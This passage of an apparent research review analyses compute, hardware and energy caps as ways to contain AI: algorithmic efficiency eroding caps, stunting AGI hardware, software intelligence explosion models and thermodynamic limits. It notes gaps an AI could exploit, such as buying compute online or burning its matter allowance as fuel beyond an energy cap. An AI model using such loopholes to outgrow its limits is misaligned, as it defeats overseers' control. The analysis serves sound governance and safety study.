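Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360 times over the methods of 2012, extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They take that amount of compute as the 2023 point on the trend for notable models, though the largest runs used far more. At small scales, the total gain was below 100 times. The 2024 estimate for the same period was 22,000 times. Most of the 3,360-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more data. Most of the other changes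 they tested were worth less than a factor of two each.

This is more encouraging for a budget than the headline rates. Some of the measured progress came from running a few good ideas on ever larger machines, and a compute cap would stop that part. It might also slow the search for new ideas, because an idea that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test. A commenter under *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* similarly argues that if computing had never got cheaper, researchers would not have run most of the experiments that led to the better algorithms.

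The evidence has gaps, though. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's survey also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that scaling laws describe particular designs, so a new design might not follow them. It also predicts that researchers' time will limit progress more than hardware will. A commenter replied that hardware had always been the limit and still was.

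### How a fixed cap erodes

If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a result that takes C_0 FLOP today will take

C(t) = C_0 / g^t

after t years. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP, which today would occupy ten thousand H100s for 29 days. It assumes that each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and that chips do not improve.

| Gain per year | FLOP needed after three years | Chip-days needed after three years | Years until one chip could do it in a year |
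|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 75,000 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10,700 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1,340 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 71 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

If efficiency grows threefold a year, a hundred chips could repeat today's run in 107 days. If it grows sixtyfold a year, one chip could do it in about 32 hours. An inspector could plausibly find a hundred chips but would be very unlikely to find a lone chip.

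The bottom row is not a sensible forecast, because it compounds over three years a rate that MIRI measured over about two, and it assumes that followers will keep having stronger models to learn from. If a cap stopped everyone from training larger models, followers would stop getting new ones to learn from, although those trained before the cap would still exist. The table also applies one rate at every scale, so if large runs gain more than small ones, the real decline should slow as the compute needed falls. The rate could instead rise if AI systems took over part of the research.

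A fixed cap permits more capable systems over time, even among developers who obey it. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^25 FLOP three years from now would achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. Keeping capability constant would require cutting the cap by two-thirds every year and measuring g well enough to know how much to cut.

### Frontier performance on one chip

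Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. In 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models with the best that could run at home on one top gaming chip, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500. The home models matched what the leading models had achieved 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on a set of hard science questions in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74% the following July. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

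The comparison ends in August 2025. In a 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open model, by late 2027. This evidence is newer but much weaker, since it is one speaker's forecast.

Training such models at home is still impractical. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens requires 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take a single chip achieving 10^14 FLOP per second about 570 years. So a limit on large clusters can still control who makes new models, but it does little to control who runs a model once the developer has released it.

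### Limiting one machine

A designer could instead give a single AI weak hardware. Bostrom called deliberate limits on a system's abilities "stunting". In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) suggest such limits for an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities like a human's). They would cap its operations per second at the human maximum, restrict its working memory in a similar way, and allow at most 10 gigabytes of storage. They reason that with more storage, it could keep a copy of Wikipedia and have all human knowledge available.

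These numbers are outdated. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite an upper estimate of 10^17 operations per second for the human brain. If one brain operation counts as one FLOP, which is doubtful, that limit would allow a hundred H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, these could run a thousand copies of a 100-billion-parameter model, each writing 37 words a second. The storage limit no longer works either. Epoch AI's data include an 8-billion-parameter model from May 2025 that scored 42 on a general index of ability, against 30 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model a year before. At one byte per parameter, the smaller model would fit in about 8 gigabytes.

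Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that limiting hardware is not enough. Slow hardware prevents a system from thinking much faster than a human, but the system may still think far better than a human at the same speed. They also have to assume that other safeguards stop the AI from improving its hardware or buying computing power online. Stunting an AI this way therefore depends on the same enforcement as any other budget.

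A very low limit might avoid these difficulties. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a LessWrong post, seeks a formula for whether a machine could become a dangerous AGI, given its design, speed, memory and running time. The formula would be similar to the rules engineers use to keep stored uranium from starting a chain reaction. The post describes a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, as almost certainly safe and the ten largest supercomputers as almost certainly unsafe, but cannot identify where the safe limit lies between them.

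In a later post, the same author proposed going back to computers of about 1985, such as the Atari 520ST. By a rough calculation, 64 kibibytes of total storage (65,536 bytes) would definitely be safe and two mebibytes very probably would. The author assumed that a full simulation of a human brain would need about a petabyte (10^15 bytes). The gap between "very probably safe" and "certainly enough" is therefore more than eight orders of magnitude, and practically every phone and laptop in use today falls inside it.

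In principle, mathematics could narrow the gap. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* points out that some famous proofs that certain program behavior can't be predicted apply only to machines with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states. But even 64 kibibytes of memory can be in 2^524,288 different states, a number with about 158,000 digits, which is far too many to check one by one. Checking would also require a precise definition of "dangerous".

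Experience can't establish a safe limit on compute either, for the same reason that testing can't put an upper limit on the harm a budget allows. A dangerous system running on some machine would show that the safe limit is below that machine's compute, but even a thousand harmless systems wouldn't show that the machine is within the limit, because someone might still write a dangerous program for it.

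*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, another LessWrong post, gives a reason why a tight limit might even do harm. The smallest AGI that reliably avoids hurting others would need less hardware without the parts that work out what would hurt them, so a limit between the two sizes would rule out the ethical system and permit the other. The argument assumes that those parts can be removed without breaking the system, which may be false if understanding people is part of being capable. Even then, a hardware limit would not distinguish between safe and dangerous programs of the same size.

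## Whether AI can keep improving on fixed hardware

A fixed cap on compute permits more capable systems every year, because researchers keep finding better methods. People have done most of that research so far. If AI systems took it over, each improvement would also produce better researchers, and progress might speed up without new chips. A self-sustaining acceleration of this kind is called a software intelligence explosion.

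In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, he wrote. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute that it is certain. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, and research may run short of something that AI can't supply, which on fixed hardware would most obviously be compute.

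### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development.

In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and the techniques for using a finished model, none of which requires manufacturing. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (the machines that print chips). This loop needs no extra factories, but a better design has no effect until a factory has printed new chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run more factories.

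| Loop | New hardware needed | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | None | About 3 months to train a new leading model | about 50% | about 10^12 |
| Chip technology | New chips | Many months | about 65% | about 10^6 |
| Chip production | New chips and factories | Years | about 80% | about 10^5 |

The last column shows how much each loop could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits, using energy from Earth alone. The chances apply only if AI has already taken over the relevant work and no regulation or conflict gets in the way. Forethought calls all these numbers very rough.

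A freeze on total FLOP per second stops both chip loops but not the software loop. A freeze on the number of chips is looser, because a developer could swap old chips for better ones. A ban on selling new chips would not affect the software loop, and whoever already owned the most chips would be best placed to run it.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

AI researchers think of ideas and then test them, and the tests take compute. The argument that fixed hardware will hold back an explosion starts from how well extra thinking can make up for missing tests. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson alone, sets it out with a formula that economists use for factories:

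Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, and L is cognitive labour, the research thinking done by people or AI systems. All three are multiples of today's level, so K = L = 1 gives Y = 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour.

The last symbol, ρ, determines how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements, like cooks and ovens, when σ is below 1 (that is, when ρ is negative).

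Now freeze the hardware at K = 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

Y_max = α^(1/ρ).

With equal weights (α = 0.5), this is 2^(1/|ρ|). The table shows the pace of progress for several values of ρ as labour grows.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
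| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

At ρ = −0.4, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. A value only slightly closer to zero would make that limit far higher, so the answer depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure.

The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights, which gets less attention. At ρ = −0.4, raising compute's weight, α, to two-thirds lowers the ceiling to 2.8, while cutting it to 0.2 raises the ceiling to 56. The evidence on α is mixed. If laboratories spend efficiently, α equals compute's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put α near two-thirds. But Forethought's *How quick and big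 would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by only 40%. If ρ is close to zero, that implies an α of about 0.22.

### A ceiling on speed is not a ceiling on capability

Even a severe bottleneck leaves room for a lot of progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the quality of algorithms, A, with the equation

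dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ.

F is research effort, which combines compute and labour as in the formula above. θ is a scaling constant, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. φ determines whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. If φ is below 1, the same effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains.

Suppose that F has hit its ceiling and stays there. For φ below 1, the equation then gives

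A(t) = A(0) × [1 + (1 − φ) × g × t]^(1/(1 − φ)),

where g is the growth rate at the start. Take φ = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, and suppose that algorithmic efficiency now triples every year and that automated research makes progress six times as fast, so g is about 6.6. Algorithms would become about 18 times as efficient in the first year, 300 times after five years and 1,150 times after ten. Growth slows in percentage terms but never stops, until software reaches whatever limits it has.

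An explosion is more demanding, because the growth rate itself has to keep rising. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for the case in which AI can fully replace human researchers:

- φ > 1, if σ < 1
- φ + (1 − α)λ > 1, if σ = 1
- φ + λ > 1, if σ > 1

They consider φ > 1 implausible because it would mean that an unchanging group of human researchers is enough to cause an explosion. So an explosion on fixed hardware is unlikely if compute and labour are complements, but at least possible if they are substitutes.

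### Davidson's replies to Epoch AI

In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI argued that a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Epoch used an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to ρ of about −0.4, but acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research. Davidson could not tell exactly how Epoch reached the tenfold figure, and the ceiling of about six is his reconstruction. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings of between about 2 and 100.

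Some of his replies only make the estimates less certain. Economists struggle to isolate the effect of one input, and their data usually cover about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Both points are right, but alone they could just as easily mean the bottleneck is worse than Epoch thought.

Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks. A factory with too many workers for its machines gains little from the extra workers at first, but over the years its owners find ways to use them. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. In the extreme, he suggests, they could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, replacing compute entirely. He grants that this isn't feasible, and on fixed hardware it doesn't work even in principle, because an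 AI's thinking also uses compute. An AI that simulated a neural network by reasoning through each multiplication would use far more compute than the experiment it replaced.

A better reply is that the economic estimates measure the effect of hiring more workers, while an intelligence explosion would also make workers smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Eight guesses about an imaginary company are weak evidence, but the point about quality holds because a research laboratory gains much more from brilliant staff than a washing-machine factory does.

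Davidson gives more weight to the variety of ways to improve AI. The formula assumes that the most constrained part of research limits overall progress. He thinks research may instead offer alternative routes to progress, including small experiments, better-designed experiments, better training data, and scaffolding, which is software that helps a finished model plan and use tools. Researchers would pick whichever route needed the least compute, so the objection holds only if every route needs a lot.

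He also finds the low ceilings implausible. A ceiling of six would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make progress even seven times as fast as today. He doubts any ceiling below 10 and, less strongly, any below 30, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. His estimate depends mostly on this step, which rests on his own judgement and on conversations with researchers. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

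A small survey shows how uncertain that judgement is. Five researchers considered a company that replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times the labour. Forethought reports that when asked for the overall speed-up, their answers averaged 5 times, which it converts to 10 times for software alone. When asked about each source of speed-up separately, the same people gave answers that came to 28 times for software. With equal weights, the formula gives 10 times at ρ = −0.2 and 30 times at ρ = 0, so the two survey results span nearly all of Davidson's range.

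### Whether experiments get cheaper

The reply most relevant to a hardware limit is that research depends on the number of experiments, and experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. If K is the number of experiments instead of the amount of FLOP, it grows even on fixed hardware.

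Forethought also gives the sceptic's answer, that the useful experiments are "near-frontier" ones, close in size to the largest training runs. Suppose a laboratory has 10^27 FLOP a year for experiments and trains its best model with 10^26 FLOP. A test at 1% of that size takes 10^24 FLOP, so the laboratory can run 1,000 a year. After efficiency doubles, a test that reaches the old capability level takes half as much compute, and the laboratory could run 2,000. But it will also use the new methods to train a better top model with the same 10^26 FLOP. A test at 1% of the new model's size still takes 10^24 FLOP, so the laboratory can still run only 1,000.

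Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from much smaller tests. He adds that the objection would also apply to the past decade, when algorithms kept improving even though the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments as the largest training runs outgrew the supply of AI compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4 to 5 times a year for training compute and about 3.3 times a year for the total supply of chips. At those rates, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run would fall by roughly 18% to 34% a year.

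This is good evidence that a shortage of near-frontier experiments doesn't stop progress. It is weaker evidence about fixed hardware, because the largest runs kept getting bigger throughout that decade, and many of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured pay off only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A any further does nothing until T grows.

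Experiments do come to need less compute, then, for ideas that a small test can reveal. A laboratory with fixed hardware couldn't find ideas that work only on a larger machine, and it would gradually use up the ideas suited to its size. Forethought partly allows for this by multiplying its estimate of the returns to research by 9/16. The ratio comes from one measurement of progress in image recognition, which held capability fixed and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, and another measurement, which did not hold capability fixed and found a doubling every 9 months.

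### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as their prices changed. If a company minimises its costs, then

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant,

where H is the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of compute. If compute halves in price relative to wages and the company then uses more than twice as much per employee, σ is above 1.

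This version gave σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes. A second version added the size of the company's training runs to the equation, in order to count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. It gave σ = −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

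The two versions lead to different conclusions from the same history. One uses the price of a FLOP, which fell steeply relative to wages while the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Buyers behave this way when one input can replace another. The other version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier training runs grew so fast. A company that spends a growing share of its money on something as it gets more expensive probably can't replace it with something else.

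One check counts against the first version. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. The second version has a serious problem too, because it needs each company's research compute for each year, which nobody publishes. The researchers assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second version is meant to show how companies respond when experiments become more expensive. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation.

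The one-third figure may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one, which is 27 times higher than one-third. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the result if it had stayed constant, but there is no reason to think it did. The staff counts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu are open about most of these problems and do not say which version is right. Their paper mainly shows that the answer depends on what counts as an input, and that there isn't yet enough public data to settle it.

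### Two conditions for an explosion

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI labour could sustain an acceleration if there were no shortage of experiments. He divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks.

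Neither is enough alone. If efficiency rises but some tasks still need people, the AI systems finish their part quickly and wait for the humans. If AI can do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, and the total amount of AI labour stays the same. An explosion therefore requires both of these ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

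Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research staff, and g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. s is the share of the time horizon's growth that comes from software, and k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. In this formula, σ is the elasticity of substitution between different research tasks.

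Tadepalli uses 0.92 for g_ν and 0.86 for g_R, both in natural logarithms per year, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). For capability, he uses a time horizon that doubles every 131 days and attributes 46% of its growth to software. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The capability returns are 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22).

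The efficiency condition is met if efficiency grows faster than research staff did, or more than about 2.4 times a year. Some of the yearly rates in the previous section are higher than that and some are lower, but most of them measure training efficiency rather than inference efficiency, which is what matters here.

Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

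His model, as he says, leaves out experiment compute and training compute, so a laboratory could meet both conditions and still stall for lack of either kind of compute. The problem is worse on fixed hardware, because a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. The model also never reaches full automation, and it counts superhuman skill at a task only as extra efficiency, so it could fail to predict an explosion driven by AI with far better research judgement than any person.

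### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop directly. They score capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. A model that scores one point higher should make research more productive. The extra research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms raise the next model's score. The acceleration sustains itself if one extra point leads to more than one further point:

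(return to research) × (extra research effort per point) × (points gained per unit of efficiency) > 1.

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year. From the relation between compute and index scores, they estimate the last term at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the middle term must be greater than 1/6.5, so each additional point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

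They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. The fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would give about 4% per point.

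An average over 16 points can hide a rising trend, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent return would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In a note published by METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming.

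The laboratories' own figures show AI taking on more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the code its engineers merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In an Anthropic comparison, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

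Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research is done by AI. Tadepalli describes how the company sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only aggregate shares, not the tasks or their individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the result.

The reported changes are large, but the figures measure activity more than progress. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without finding eight times as many useful ideas. None of the figures comes from a laboratory that kept its hardware fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a company would randomly assign different amounts of labour and experiment compute to its research teams and compare their progress. They admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make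 with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How far software could go

An acceleration could stop early because AI may speed up only some parts of the research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, the total falls by only half. Other improvements soon reach a limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such obstacles to produce "growth spurts", in which rapid progress stalls until AI can help with the part holding it back.

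Progress may also be narrow. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics, programming and the design of algorithms. A system could become superhuman at these without gaining the judgement to run a company or negotiate a treaty. It would then be too narrow to count as a superintelligence. Narrow progress might still lead to broader abilities, for example if the system discovered a way to learn new skills from very little data.

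In a paper for Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how much room software has to improve. They start from an AI that can do all AI research and assume that training it took about 10^28 FLOP. A human brain performs the equivalent of perhaps 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning, so matching human efficiency would reduce training compute by a factor of about 10^4, with an uncertainty range of 10^2 to 10^6.

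The paper then lists ways software could become more efficient than the brain. A brain sees far less data than would be ideal for its size, and correcting this might save a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better and more relevant teaching material might save a factor of 9 to 3,000. Freedom from biological constraints, such as slow signals between distant neurons, might save a factor of 3 to 100. With a few smaller items, these factors multiply to between 10^4 and 10^14, but the paper lowers the upper figure to 10^10 in case some gains were counted twice. Altogether, software could improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16.

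Multiplying a list of guesses gives a very unreliable total, and the paper calls this a "massive remaining uncertainty". The largest measured gain it mentions is a roughly 100-fold drop over three years in the cost of training a model like GPT-2. Still, the brain suggests that today's methods are far from the limit, if the estimate of how much computing it does is roughly right.

In their simulations, AI had about a 60% chance of making at least three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within one year on fixed compute, and about a 20% chance of making ten years' worth. But the simulations set ρ to zero, which removes the ceiling on research speed, and Davidson has said that zero is probably a bit too high. In his essay on compute bottlenecks, he allowed for a ceiling and gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without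 new hardware. Those odds are his personal judgement, but odds close to zero would be hard to defend on the evidence so far. Slower progress over several years is considerably more likely, because it doesn't require an explosion.

To illustrate such progress, Forethought cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a millionfold rise in effective compute might mean. That is the low end of the range for how much software could still improve. A company might start with 30,000 AIs, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. On the same hardware, it could end with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would surpass the top human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a median one. If their abilities were broad, these AIs would be superintelligent.

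These figures describe how much a system could improve with a fixed, very large amount of compute. Davidson and Houlden did not estimate how far training compute could shrink without reducing capability, so their range is little help in estimating what a single chip or a laptop could run.

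## Energy and matter as the unit of account

Better software can keep raising what a fixed set of chips achieves, but the chips still need electricity, and so does any robot or factory that an AI might control. Utilities already meter electricity, and because nobody can create energy from nothing, the books have to balance. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, write the balance for a machine inside a chosen boundary as

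energy consumed = heat released + work done outside + energy stored + change in internal energy.

A computer does almost no work on the outside world and stores very little energy, so nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. The operator has to remove that heat, which makes heavy computing hard to hide.

Steunebrink and colleagues treat energy, input and time as the basic resources. Input is all the data the machine has received since it was first switched on, and they count it as a resource because no machine can observe the whole world at once. An energy cap with a deadline doesn't limit input, and an AI that assembles a plan from thousands of published papers uses a lot of it. They also count a run as failed if it crosses any threshold, even by one joule, but this only defines failure, and something else has to cut the power.

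Steunebrink and colleagues regard materials as, strictly speaking, a form of energy, though they allow counting them separately where practical. A budget needs separate counts because, by E = mc², the ten kilograms of matter in soreff's list are equivalent to 9 × 10^17 joules. That is ninety billion times the list's energy allowance of ten megajoules, and known power sources can release less than 1% of the matter's energy. The usable energy depends on the kind of material. Ten kilograms of petrol hold about 450 megajoules of chemical energy, so an AI could burn its matter allowance and get 45 times its energy allowance, unless the energy limit covers fuel as well as electricity.

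### How much computing ten megajoules buys

The earlier estimate that ten megajoules powers about 5.7 × 10^18 FLOP, or just under four hours on one H100, counts only the chip's own electricity. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 megawatts with their servers and network switches. If the meter covered all this equipment, a ten-megajoule budget would run one H100 for less than two hours.

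The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the same energy would keep one going for 5.8 days.

Physics sets a floor far below both. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. Erasure forces two possible states of a memory cell into one, and the lost disorder has to reappear in the surroundings. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit, so ten megajoules would pay for about 3.5 × 10^27 erasures.

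Converting erasures to FLOP requires another assumption, about how many bits each operation erases. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers erases about N bits in an ideal design and N log N bits in a more realistic one. For 16-bit numbers, using base-2 logarithms, that is 16 to 64 bits. At Landauer's limit, ten megajoules would then allow between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at least five times the compute of the training run that would occupy ten thousand H100s for 29 days. The H100 uses ten to forty million times as much energy per operation as the limit requires.

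Even this limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer, which could run every step backwards, would avoid it in principle. Sandberg notes in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) that correcting errors would still use energy. Cooling an ordinary computer lowers the limit, but on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

### How much thinking that is

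The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. The table shows how much human-level thinking ten megajoules would power at each figure. The last column assumes that each FLOP erases 64 bits.

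| FLOP per second to match a brain | On an H100 | At Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6.6 days | 170,000 years |
| 10^15 | 95 minutes | 1,700 years |
| 10^17 | 57 seconds | 17 years |
| 10^21 | 0.006 seconds | 15 hours |

Carlsmith gets his plausible range by counting the brain's parts. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each carries very roughly 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and he allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17. He also shows how badly this method can mislead by applying it to Nvidia's V100 chip. Counting one FLOP per clock cycle for each of its 20 billion transistors gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, about 200,000 times what the chip can do.

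Another method scales up from a well-understood part of the nervous system, such as the retina. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated 10^9 calculations a second for a whole human retina. A later neural network that imitated cells from a salamander's retina needed about twice as many for each cell in a typical experiment, although the number per cell would fall in a larger model.

The brain's power supply puts an upper bound on its computation. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. If a FLOP erases 64 bits, a brain doing the equivalent of 10^21 FLOP per second would need about 190 watts, which is a reason to doubt the bottom row. Carlsmith considers this kind of argument persuasive but not conclusive.

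In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss drew reassurance from a calculation that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than ten terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses. Sandberg replied that, with the average computer of the time, that much power would supply 4 × 10^20 operations a second, more than most estimates of the brain's computation. Three H100s, which together draw about as much power as an electric kettle, would match Carlsmith's middle estimate.

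The brain shows that 20 watts is enough for human thought, but not how little energy a different design would need. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour, while a 100-watt processor running for ten microseconds uses a thousandth of a joule. Nobody knows whether the energy needed for scientific judgement could be cut as sharply, or how hard it would be to write software as energy-efficient as a brain. Sandberg concluded that energy estimates are too loose to be a reassuring constraint, and the table supports his conclusion. Ten megajoules may well be too little for a long research project on today's chips, but physics would permit centuries of thought on the same energy.

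### How an energy cap loosens

Nvidia's Titan X, a chip from 2015, used 0.04 nanojoules per FLOP by Sandberg's figures. The H100, released in 2022, uses about 0.0007 nanojoules at its full rating, though at lower numerical precision. Energy efficiency thus improved 57-fold in seven years, or about 1.8-fold a year.

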